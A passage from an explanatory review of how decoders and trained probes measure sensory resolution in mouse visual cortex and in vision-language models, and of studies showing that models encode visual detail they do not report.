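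*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* tested for a limit in mouse V1, using 273 to 386 neurons per session and drifting patterns at 10% contrast. It compared unlimited growth with the formula

I(N) = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where N is the number of neurons, c is the information that each neuron adds in a small population, and I∞ is the limit. The limited version fitted better for almost all comparisons between directions. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron to remove shared noise, the information grew in proportion to N instead.

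The study estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the limiting information. V1 contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its code would be highly redundant. By the formula, reaching 95% of the limit takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half of it. If reaching 95% took 20,000 neurons, a recording of 329 neurons, the study's average, would capture about 24% of the limit. The resulting threshold would be about twice the lowest possible.

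Stringer and colleagues saw no such levelling off with roughly 20,000 neurons, and estimated by extrapolation that the threshold would be about 0.1° with unlimited neurons and trials. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the work, suggested in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021) that studies that found a closer match between neural and behavioural thresholds had recorded too few neurons.

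A rough calculation supports him. The *Scaling* study's example threshold of 15.2° would fall to about 2° with 20,000 neurons if information grew in proportion to their number, but only to 7.6° if information levelled off and 20,000 neurons carried 95% of its maximum. The threshold of 1.86° for faint drifting patterns is much closer to 2° than to 7.6°. The two experiments differed in contrast, range of angles and definition of threshold, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

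Even if a limit on neural precision were firmly established, behaviour might fall well short of it. A limit of 10° would be close to what mice achieve, but the limit could also be as fine as 0.1°. Similarly, when a small pool of neurons matches behaviour, the brain as a whole may still carry more precise information. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* estimated that 50 to 100 mouse neurons could account for performance with barely visible patterns, but a decoder with access to more neurons might have outperformed the mice.

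### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from large recordings in animals performing the task, with the same stimuli and criterion for both thresholds. Neuroscience News' *Spying on Thousands of Neurons in the Brain’s Vision Center Simultaneously* describes one such recording, in which researchers followed more than 21,000 neurons across eight cortical areas over five days while mice performed a visual discrimination task. If the decoder threshold levelled off near the behavioural threshold as neurons and trials were added, that would favour the limited-information model. If it kept falling, the animals' readout would have to be inefficient.

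Choice correlations can help show which information the animal uses. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose measuring them while one brain area is inactive, because their two explanations for VIP predict different results. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto discuss a related measure, *intersection information*, in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (2026). It counts only the encoded information that also informs the animal's choice. In their illustration, neurons encode a stimulus in spike times precise to 2 milliseconds, but the animal's choices depend on spike timing only to a precision of 4 milliseconds.

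Intervening in neural activity gives stronger evidence about how the brain uses it. In *First spikes*, silencing V1 in mice 80 milliseconds after its response began reduced accuracy more for orientations 15° apart than for those 45° apart. The mice therefore needed V1 for the finer judgement, but silencing a whole area cannot show how efficiently the brain reads its activity. An experimenter could test this by using direct stimulation to add small amounts of activity in the pattern that the best decoder uses. The animal's choices should shift about as much as the decoder's if its brain reads this pattern efficiently, and change little if its brain ignores it.

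### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can make the same comparison in AI models whose encoders hold details that their answers lack, again taking both thresholds from the same trials. They can record every unit in a layer, so they avoid the main difficulty of the mouse studies, which had to extrapolate from a few hundred neurons. They still have to train the decoder on a limited number of examples.

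Biological noise does not carry over to artificial neural networks. In 56 of their experiments, Britten and colleagues included trials that repeated exactly the same dot pattern for a given strength and direction of motion. Repeating the pattern had no detectable effect on the neuronal or behavioural thresholds, so the variability in responses came mainly from inside the monkeys. In a network without internal noise, repeating a pattern would provide no new information.

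Noise in a network's inputs can still limit its discrimination. Suppose a researcher chooses angles for two lines, then adds an independent random tilt with a standard deviation of 1° to each before drawing them. The network has to judge which line she intended to lean further. It cannot distinguish the random tilts from intended differences, so no layer can support a threshold below about 0.95°, however many units it has.

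## Can a trained probe measure resolution directly?

In an artificial network, a researcher can train a probe on a layer's activations and measure the probe's threshold like any other observer's. This decoder threshold describes the representation more directly than the model's answers do, but it also depends on the type of probe, the training examples and the part of the layer that the probe receives.

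### A recipe and an example

The researcher freezes the network so that only the probe learns. She chooses a layer and position, shows the network many pictures of lines at a reference tilt of 20° and of lines that lean slightly further, and records the vector for each picture. As in the behavioural test, she varies the lines' position, length and thickness. She trains the probe on some of the pictures and keeps the rest for testing. In their scatterplot experiment, Reda and colleagues kept the two sets separate by generating the plots from different random seeds.

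A linear probe turns a vector r into a score, wᵀr + b, and training adjusts w and b so that lines that lean further get higher scores. On each test trial, the researcher takes one new picture of the reference and one new picture of a comparison line, and counts the trial as correct if the comparison line scores higher. This is a two-alternative forced-choice task with the probe as the observer. The invented tilt experiment might give these results:

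| Difference in tilt | Correct answers out of 200 | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125° | 117 | 58.5% |
| 0.25° | 132 | 66% |
| 0.5° | 160 | 80% |
| 1° | 191 | 95.5% |

Linear interpolation puts the 75% point at 0.25 + (9/14) × 0.25, or about 0.41°. The same method gave 3.3° for the model's own answers, eight times as high. If d′ is proportional to the difference, the model's readout efficiency is at most (1/8)², or about 1.6%. It could be lower, because a better probe might have a threshold below 0.41°.

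### What success and failure mean

A probe can't beat chance on new pictures unless the vectors contain information about the labels. Apart from sampling error, its threshold is therefore an upper limit on the best readout's threshold. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express the same idea in terms of information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

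Here T is the label and R is the representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. With two equally likely labels, H(T) is 1 bit. If H_q(T | R) is 0.3 bits, the representation contains at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about the label.

A probe's failure doesn't set an upper limit on the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of BERT, a language model from Google, and from fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and not on its context. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so BERT's vectors seemed to contain less information. But BERT's vectors almost certainly identify the word as well as its context,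 in which case they can't contain less information than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data.

A probe's success also needs careful interpretation, because the bound applies to the labels, whatever feature the probe uses to predict them. If the lines that lean further are also longer, the probe may succeed by measuring length.

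### Why a probe can fit almost any labels

A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With 1,000 training pictures, it can almost always fit every label perfectly, even if the researcher chose the labels by tossing a coin. A linear probe can fit any labelling of n vectors if n is at most one more than the number of dimensions, unless the vectors have a special arrangement, such as three on a straight line. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a representation separates the stimuli.

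Testing on new pictures reveals when a probe was trained on coin-toss labels, because it will get about half of the new labels right. With real labels, training on too few examples usually makes the resolution look coarser than it is, because many sets of weights fit the training pictures perfectly and most of them perform worse on new pictures than the best weights would.

A careless split between training and test pictures has the opposite effect. Identical pictures give identical vectors, so a probe can memorise the label of any picture that appears in both sets, even a random label. Near-duplicates cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

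One remedy is to test on stimulus values that were not used to train the probe. *Blindfold learning of an accurate neural metric* (2017) applied this kind of method to recordings from neurons.

It took a single direction from the responses to a reference stimulus and to the largest change in that stimulus. It then calculated how often the response to a given change lay further along that direction than the response to the reference. One could likewise train a tilt probe on lines at 20° and 22° and test it at 20.5°. If the probe fails, the representation may still separate 20° from 20.5°, but along a different direction from the one that separates 20° from 22°. Testing on new tilts also doesn't prevent the probe from using line length.

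### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a *control task* by giving each distinct word the same random tag wherever it appeared. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

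| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise far more. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang also raised selectivity by using fewer training examples or penalising large weights, but dropout did not reliably help.

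Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest bound on how much information a representation contains. This advice suits a researcher who wants to measure that information. Selectivity is more useful for judging whether a probe's accuracy comes mainly from the representation or from the probe's own learning.

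Control accuracy also depends on the representation, since a vector that clearly identifies a word makes its random tag easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. This made it appear to be the least selective probe tested, which conflicted with the paper's other results. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

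Hewitt and Liang's control does not transfer directly to tilted lines. If every picture is new and has a random label, the probe has nothing to memorise and will score about 50%. The researcher can instead check whether the probe relies on some other feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Copying works more often for states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For tilt, the researcher could shuffle the labels among lines of the same length.

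### Description length

Probes trained on two layers may reach the same accuracy even if one needs many more examples than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture this difference by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. If Alice has the vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors, the *description length* is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels, including the bits that describe the probe.

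In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its vectors, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

In this invented example, Alice sends 800 labels with two possible values:

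| Labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 290 | 410 |

The probes end up equally accurate, but layer A has the shorter description because its probe learns faster. Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, whose length directly includes the bits needed to specify the probe's weights to the required precision. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task. The variational description lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits, and the online code gave similar lengths.

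Selectivity and description length can favour different layers. Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer, whereas Voita and Titov found a shorter description of the real labels in the first. Description length is also measured in bits rather than degrees of tilt, and it depends on the number of examples. It therefore supplements a decoder threshold by showing how difficult it was to extract the labels.

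### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, and they mention one possible attempt to define this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

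A predictor's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(T | R) is the lowest loss that any predictor in V can achieve using the representation, and H_V(T) is the lowest loss without it. If V contains every possible predictor, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) equals ordinary mutual information.

For example, a linear probe gets no usable information about orientation from the edge-detecting neuron of Yang and colleagues because the neuron's positive and negative responses cancel out, but a probe that squares the responses does get usable information. The neuron is a simple case of what *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as high total but low usable information.

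Because usable information depends on V, it can increase from layer to layer even though total information cannot. A decoder threshold also depends on V, so a researcher should report the two together, for example as "0.41° for a linear probe".

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The limit is larger when the family V is more complex, and quadrupling the number of examples typically halves it. A simple family makes usable information easier to estimate but may miss information that the network's later layers can use. No definition of usable information specifies which family best matches those layers.

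### How pooling can hide a difference

A vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image, but researchers often give the probe only the average of these vectors. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested what this average loses. They froze SigLIP, which was trained on images and their captions and divides each picture into 729 patches. Each test picture contained a small target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe had to identify the target's combination of colour and shape. Some of the other objects shared the target's colour and others its shape, but none had any of the six target combinations.

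They compared a plain average of the patches with a *foveated* readout, which learns to give some patches more weight than others. It learned these weights from the labels alone, without being given the target's location. A third readout, the oracle, averaged only the patches that contained the target. A probe got credit only if it correctly classified both the original picture and an edited version in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. The swap kept the number of each colour and shape the same.

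| Readout | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 3.5% |
| Foveated | 93.5% |
| Oracle | 99.3% |
| Chance | 2.8% |

All of these readouts scored at least 99.6% when the target appeared alone. Linear probes showed the same pattern, so the foveated readout's success was not due to a more powerful classifier.

On single pictures, the probe trained on the average scored between 45% and 66%, depending on the amount of clutter, compared with 17% for chance. Its accuracy rose or fell by more than 20 percentage points when Michalkiewicz and colleagues changed the number of objects that shared a shape with one of the targets. The probe was apparently relying on which colours and shapes were common in the whole picture. Ordinary held-out accuracy would have misleadingly suggested that the average encoded the target's combination.

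Averaging weakens a local difference because most patches don't change. If an edit changes M of N patches, the average moves by only M/N times the mean change in those patches. Averaging also reduces the noise, but not enough to compensate. If each patch has independent noise of equal size, averaging all N patches instead of the M relevant ones multiplies d′ by √(M/N). For a target that covers 4 of 729 patches, this factor is 2/27, so the threshold would be 13.5 times as high. Clutter can make the loss worse because other objects add variation.

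The gap was smaller in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animals on the left and right, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were correct. The average scored 4.3%, a foveated readout guided by the question scored 17.0%, and the oracle scored 33.0%. They attribute the oracle's low score largely to unreliable labels and objects with several colours.

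Attention probes have also recovered exact counts of the blocks of each colour in a picture, a task at which probes on averaged features almost always failed. But the attention probes had more training examples, so pooling may explain only part of the difference.

### From decodable to used

A probe's success doesn't show whether the network's later layers use the same information. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the network's answers.

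In *patching*, she copies activations from one run of the network into another. For example, she could ask the model whether a line leans more than 24°, show it a line at 20°, and replace one vector with the corresponding vector from a run with a line at 28°. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", something in that vector affects the answer. The patch copies everything in the vector, so she can attribute the effect to tilt only if the two pictures match in every other respect. If the answer stays the same, the model may be getting the tilt from other positions.

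*Ablation* removes information, for example by setting the component of each vector along a chosen direction to its average value. If the model relies on that component, its behavioural threshold should rise. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the vector. If the addition matches the effect of one extra degree of tilt, and the model uses it as it would a real degree, the 50% point of the model's psychometric function should move by about 1°.

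The probe's weights can be the wrong direction to ablate or steer along. In the two-unit example, the responses increase by 3 and 4 per unit of stimulus, and each unit's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise correlation is 0.75, the best weights are (0, 1), which ignore the first unit and give a d′ of 4. Suppose the network's later layers read only the first unit, which has a d′ of 3. Ablating or steering along the probe's weights would then change only the second unit and have no effect on the answers, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the stimulus information in this layer. Steering along (3, 4), the change that the stimulus produces, would also change the first unit and therefore affect the answers.

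Interventions can also produce false positives. A large change may create activations that no real picture produces, which may make the answers worse for reasons unrelated to tilt. The researcher can check for general damage by asking about something else, such as which line is longer. Steering may also make the word "yes" more likely. The researcher can separate this bias from a change in the tilt the model reports by reversing the question, so that "no" becomes the answer for lines that lean further.

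## How much detail do models encode but fail to report?

Several studies have compared a vision-language model's answers with a direct readout of its activations, and most found the readout far more accurate. This resembles the mouse result, in which a decoder's threshold was many times finer than the animals'. But most of the model studies measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions and did not measure a threshold. Many also trained the readout, but not the model, on the task.

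### Chance-level answers from capable encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that differed only in their vision encoder. In each model, a small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors that Vicuna, a language model, can process. Training left the encoders unchanged, so a readout of an encoder used the same representation that the full model received.

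Three of the six tasks involved matching. Each gave the model one picture with a dot and another with four lettered dots, and the model had to pick the lettered dot that marked the same point of the scene, the same part of a similar object, or a part with the same function. The other three were to decide which of two objects was closer to the camera, which of two pictures matched the art style of a third, and which of three or four pictures showed a different object from the rest.

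For the matching tasks, the readout selected whichever of the four lettered dots had the encoder vector most similar to the one at the reference dot. Only the depth readout needed training, which used a separate set of images. The table shows averages over the four encoders.

| Task | Encoder readout | Model's answers | Answers to a blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point | 68% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
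| Same part | 43% | 28% | 31% | 25% |
| Same function | 33% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| Depth | 86% | 64% | 61% | 50% |
| Art style | 73% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Different object | 54% | 32% | 31% | 25–33% |

On four of the tasks, the models were no more than about one percentage point more accurate with the real image than with a blank one. They also chose each letter about as often with a blank image as with a real one. Favouring a letter regardless of the image can push a score below chance if that letter is seldom correct. We can therefore learn very little from these answers about how finely the encoder separates its inputs.

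Models' answers are also a poor guide to which encoder is best. DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, had the most accurate readout on five of the six tasks, but the model that used it did not give the most accurate answers on any of them.

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, found a similar gap with much simpler pictures. Each picture showed a set of blue points and a set of red points that differed by a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. One question was which way the red points should move to match the blue ones. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 47–52% across the question types. Linear probes on several vision encoders, including those of the tested models, identified the direction of the change with 83–85% accuracy.

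Confusion about the question does not explain the open models' failure. When the researchers gave one of them, LLaVA-NeXT, the coordinates of points along a line as text, its accuracy on direction rose from 41% to 85%. Three other vision-language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did not share the failure and scored between 77% and 83%. Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight question types.

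### Where does the model stop using the information?

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One was that the projector and the language model degrade the visual information. They repeated their readouts on the image vectors inside the language model, and accuracy mostly did not drop from layer to layer. The main exception was the last layer, where DINOv2's features became much less useful for matching functions and art styles. They suggest that this layer loses visual detail to produce text.

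Another explanation was that the models needed a better prompt. The researchers placed one, five or ten vectors before the question and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A single vector improved accuracy slightly and more vectors added little, so accuracy stayed below the encoder readout's in every case.

The remaining explanation was that the language model fails to use the visual information it receives. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. After that tuning, the model's attention fell more consistently on the marked points, and its preference for particular letters weakened. They measured this preference by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chose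 each letter and how often that letter was correct. For matching the same point, the distance was 0.49 before tuning. Tuning the language model reduced it to 0.12 and tuning the projector reduced it to 0.36, while tuning the encoder barely changed it, at 0.50.

Gazak and colleagues traced the signal further, to the position where the model produces its answer. Linear probes at that position distinguished left from right with 80–86% accuracy, even in the last layer, but the models' own answers were no more accurate than chance. When a model was wrong, the correct word was typically its second choice out of tens of thousands, so it had narrowed the options to the right pair.

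The final step in these models is a linear readout that scores each word by a weighted sum of the activations, so the preference for "left" over "right" depends on one fixed set of weights. These weights were at an angle of 81–88° to the probe's weights. This angle alone doesn't explain why models fail to report what they encode, because it stayed in the same range after fine-tuning, when some models picked the correct word 94–98% of the time. The readout in the earlier two-unit example performed at chance because its weights were perpendicular to the signal, but even a weak signal along the output weights is enough if the noise along them is also weak.

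This result is a reason for caution about a similar argument on counting. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four models pictures of one to nine objects. They trained some probes to predict the true count from the vector for the last token, and others to predict the model's answer. Most types of probe scored above 80% on the true count, while the models' accuracy on the four sets of artificial pictures ranged from 24% to 92%. The true count also became decodable in earlier layers than the model's answer.

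For the non-linear probes, the weights that predicted the true count were nearly perpendicular to those that predicted the model's answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the correct count is only weakly connected to the part of the representation that drives the output. However, each set had only 936 training pictures, too few to determine the weights of such probes reliably. Training two probes for the true count on different pictures would show how much of the angle comes from limited data.

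Watanabe and colleagues place Qwen2.5-VL-32B's error in the late layers. They used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to earlier layers. In their picture, the line points to the topmost dot, so the correct answer is 1. They began the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and recorded the probability of each digit as the next token. Between layers 35 and 45 of 64, 1 became the most likely digit, and its probability peaked at 0.40–0.50. By the last layer, its probability had fallen to 0.04, and 5 was the most likely digit, at 0.29.

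They interpret this as a correct estimate that later layers overwrite. But the middle layers may simply be biased towards the digit 1, and a picture in which 1 is the right answer can't rule this out. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments separate the two explanations by using lines that point to the middle of the column.

### Is the gap one of resolution?

The Watanabe experiment is the closest of these studies to the tilted lines because it measures the probe's errors and the answers' errors in the same unit. The probe that received the encoder's full output to the language model had an average error of 0.61 dots. Watanabe and colleagues compared the answers with a probe error of 0.71 dots. The answers' errors of 4.22 and 5.60 dots were about six and eight times that figure.

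These ratios combine bias with spread, and only spread limits discrimination. When counting from the top, the model chose dot 5.22 on average, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 0.90 dots over 60 trials. If the probe's errors follow a normal curve centred on the right dot, an average error of 0.71 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.89. So if the model's answers moved down by one dot whenever the line's target did, its threshold would be nearly the same as the probe's, and the entire gap would be bias. But the test used only one picture, so the answers might instead stay near dot 5 at every angle, in which case the model has no measurable threshold. The spread also depends on the temperature, which was 1.

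People make the same mistake. The average choice among 131 participants was dot 4.65, counting from the top, and only six answered correctly. Yet people can distinguish lines that differ by only a few degrees, so a large error on this task does not rule out fine resolution.

The probe's accuracy can't be converted directly into a threshold either. Its 68 pictures showed 17 angles in four versions each, and the researchers held out one picture at a time. The probe was therefore trained on three other pictures of each test angle, and its error on a new angle could be larger.

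*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data that come closer to a threshold, although it does not fit one. The models had to transcribe a grid of coloured squares as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. Every picture was 512 pixels wide, so grids with more squares had smaller squares. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 71% of the squares correctly in a 4×4 grid, where each square is 128 pixels wide, but only 35% in a 12×12 grid. A probe, a small convolutional network trained to read the grid from the model's frozen encoder, got every square right in a 32×32 grid and 72% in a 48×48 grid, where each square is less than 11 pixels wide. The model's transcriptions therefore needed squares about 12 times as wide as the probe did to reach just over 70% accuracy.

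This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in resolution. The model had to write the numbers in order and keep its place in the grid, while the probe predicted all the squares at once. The open models' errors generally increased towards the right and bottom of the grid, as one would expect if they were losing their place. GPT-5-mini scored 0% on 32×32 grids, far below guessing, which suggests that something other than poor vision made its output unusable. Asking for the colour of a single square would remove most of these problems.

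It is also unclear where the detail is lost. The probe received the encoder's features before the model compressed them into fewer vectors for the language model. This compression may remove some of the detail before it reaches the language model.

In text-only tasks, too, a model can encode facts that it doesn't report. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and measured how often the correct one scored higher, as in a two-choice task. They compared scores from the language model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its activations. Across three open models, the probe favoured the correct answer more often, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

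The hidden information here is which of two names answers the question, and it comes from facts stored in the model's weights. The names themselves are easy to tell apart as text, so an experimenter has no small difference in the input to vary and no threshold to measure. This gap is therefore unrelated to sensory resolution.

### Repair by prompting

If a model encodes the right answer, a better prompt might get the model to report it. Watanabe and colleagues tried several prompts, with 20 trials each. With no added instruction, the average answer was dot 5.45.

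| Addition to the prompt | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Names the Watanabe illusion | 5.35 |
| Tells the model to ignore prior knowledge | 5.20 |
| Asks it to describe the slope first | 5.10 |
| Hints that such lines usually hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| States that the correct answer is dot 1 | 1.35 |

Only the last two made much difference, and both revealed part or all of the answer. The researchers also tried 390 descriptions of an observer or a situation, such as a poet or a forest in dense fog, and the average answers ranged from 5.52 to 6.40. Similarly, *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples significantly improved judgements of depth order.

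A prompt can help more when the model has misunderstood what to do. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested counting in 1,586 photographs with features designed to mislead. Adding a cue about the intended way of counting raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding a realistic scenario without this cue did not improve accuracy overall. The cue often helped more capable models more, so greater general ability does not ensure that a model picks the right procedure unaided.

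Highlighting part of the picture can also help. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the attention in a model's deep layers to find the relevant region, then highlighted it by masking. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training. The result is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that successful fine-tuning directed attention to the marked points.

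El-Shangiti and colleagues instead asked the model to count again when a probe on its activations predicted an error. This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on pictures of objects with mixed colours and shapes, from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again for every picture worked about as well in that case, at 50.9%, but sometimes made other models less accurate.

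Part of these gains may come from elimination. The second prompt rules out the model's first answer, leaving eight of the nine possible counts. For InternVL2-4B on the mixed pictures, replacing every wrong answer with a random guess among the other eight counts would have added about 8 of the 15.6 points. The smaller InternVL2-1B gained less than this strategy would have on three of the four artificial sets. A correct second answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had encoded the right count all along.

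### Repair by steering

El-Shangiti and colleagues also changed InternVL2-1B's activations directly. For each picture, they took the probe's weights for the true count, subtracted its weights for the count the model had given, and added a multiple of the result to the last token's vector. On the pictures with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% with the best multiple. On two other sets, it rose by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions had little effect or reduced accuracy, and very large changes along the probe's direction also reduced it.

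The later layers therefore respond to this direction, and their response affects the count. But the researcher needs the true count to choose the direction, so the method cannot correct a model on a new picture. The method also supplies the right answer from outside the model, which could help even if the later layers normally did not use the model's own information about the count. A stricter test would choose the direction from the probe's prediction on pictures left out of its training, so that any improvement would have to come from information in the activations.

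### Repair by fine-tuning

Gazak and colleagues trained the four open models on 1,000 examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable adjustments to a network's weights. The models improved by 25 to 35 percentage points. The accuracy of probes on their encoders changed by less than one point, so better visual features do not explain the improvement.

The researchers then restricted the training to different parts of the language model. Adjusting only the early and middle layers produced 96–102% of the gain from adjusting all layers in three of the models, and more than the full gain in Qwen2.5-VL. Adjusting only the last layers produced between −3% and 17% of that gain. A probe could already read the answer just before the output. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers had encoded the signal in a form that the last layers could not convert into a word,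 and that fine-tuning changed that form.

Training repaired only a narrow set of failures. Training Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 rotation examples left its accuracy on the direction of rotation at chance (51%) and reduced its accuracy on shifts from 47% to 30.5%. Training it only on pictures with ordinary x–y axes lowered its accuracy on polar coordinates from 51% to 26%, because it answered with x–y directions. For three of the models, new colours lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 percentage points, and swapping the roles of the red and blue points lowered it by 17 to 26.

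Fine-tuning led the models to associate certain visual features with certain words, partly through the colours in the training pictures, but it did not give them general access to the information in the encoder.

### Is the comparison fair?

A probe usually learns from labelled examples of the exact task, while the model answers a single question without seeing any. Some of the gap in their scores may therefore come from this difference in training. A low score without examples still matters to users, but it does not show that the model cannot extract the information.

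Most of Fu and colleagues' readouts needed no training, so this objection applies less to their results. But the researchers gave the readouts other advantages by choosing a suitable calculation for each task and supplying the exact positions of the dots. The model had to find the dots in the pictures, match them to their letters and work out what the question required. A failure at any of these steps would count against it, even if it could compare the points perfectly.

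Training the model on the task makes the comparison fairer. In the experiment with trainable prompt vectors, 1,000 examples were not enough to close the gap. In Sophon, LoRA on the early and middle layers brought three models to 82–86%, about the same as the encoder probes' 83–85%, although the two scores cover different mixes of questions. Qwen2.5-VL reached only 71%. For the other three models, the result confirms that the visual signal was usable, and much of the original gap seems to have come from a lack of training in turning that signal into an answer.

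The probes may also use cues that the researcher did not intend. In the artificial counting pictures, every object had a fixed size and none overlapped, so the total coloured area increased with the count. A probe could predict the number partly from this area, even if the model did not represent separate objects and could not count them.

To measure resolution fairly, a study would give both observers the same pictures, number of training examples and criterion. It would test several sizes of difference and ask for a single choice, which leaves little room for mistakes in writing the answer. None of these studies meets all of these conditions, so their results don't reliably estimate readout efficiency for discrimination.

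### When the encoder is the weaker part

The encoder itself limits performance on some tasks. In Sophon, the probes reached 97–100% on shifts and changes of scale, but only 57–78% on rotation. Rotation was therefore harder to read from the representation, which may be why fine-tuning failed to help. But this difficulty does not fully explain the answers. Qwen2.5-VL answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation, so it did not use even the information that a linear probe could find.

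Gazak and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced failures in vision-language models to weaknesses in the representations of CLIP, a widely used encoder. Fu and colleagues found one case of this kind with InternVL, which could not solve a task that a readout of its encoder could not easily solve.

The Grid2Matrix probes also failed on very fine grids. With squares 8 pixels wide, they were right on 69% of squares for InternVL3.5-8B and 55% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their errors clustered at the same positions in the picture whatever the grid size, which suggests that the encoders have stable weak spots. The probes were also less accurate on squares that crossed a boundary between the encoder's patches. A better prompt would not recover detail that the encoder has lost, but a stronger probe might recover some of what these probes missed.

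In other cases, the language model compensates for weak visual features. Fu and colleagues found that one encoder's image vectors supported better judgements of art style in the language model's later layers than at the encoder's output. Later layers can make existing information easier to read, as in the image-recognition networks Dekel studied.

A larger language model can also make better use of a poorer representation. In the Qwen3-VL family, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to recover 82% of the squares in a 48×48 grid from the encoder of the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only 72% from the encoder of the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. Yet the larger models transcribed the grids more accurately. Ranking the encoders by the models' answers would therefore reverse the probe's ranking.

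## Does the geometry of a representation predict where thresholds fall?

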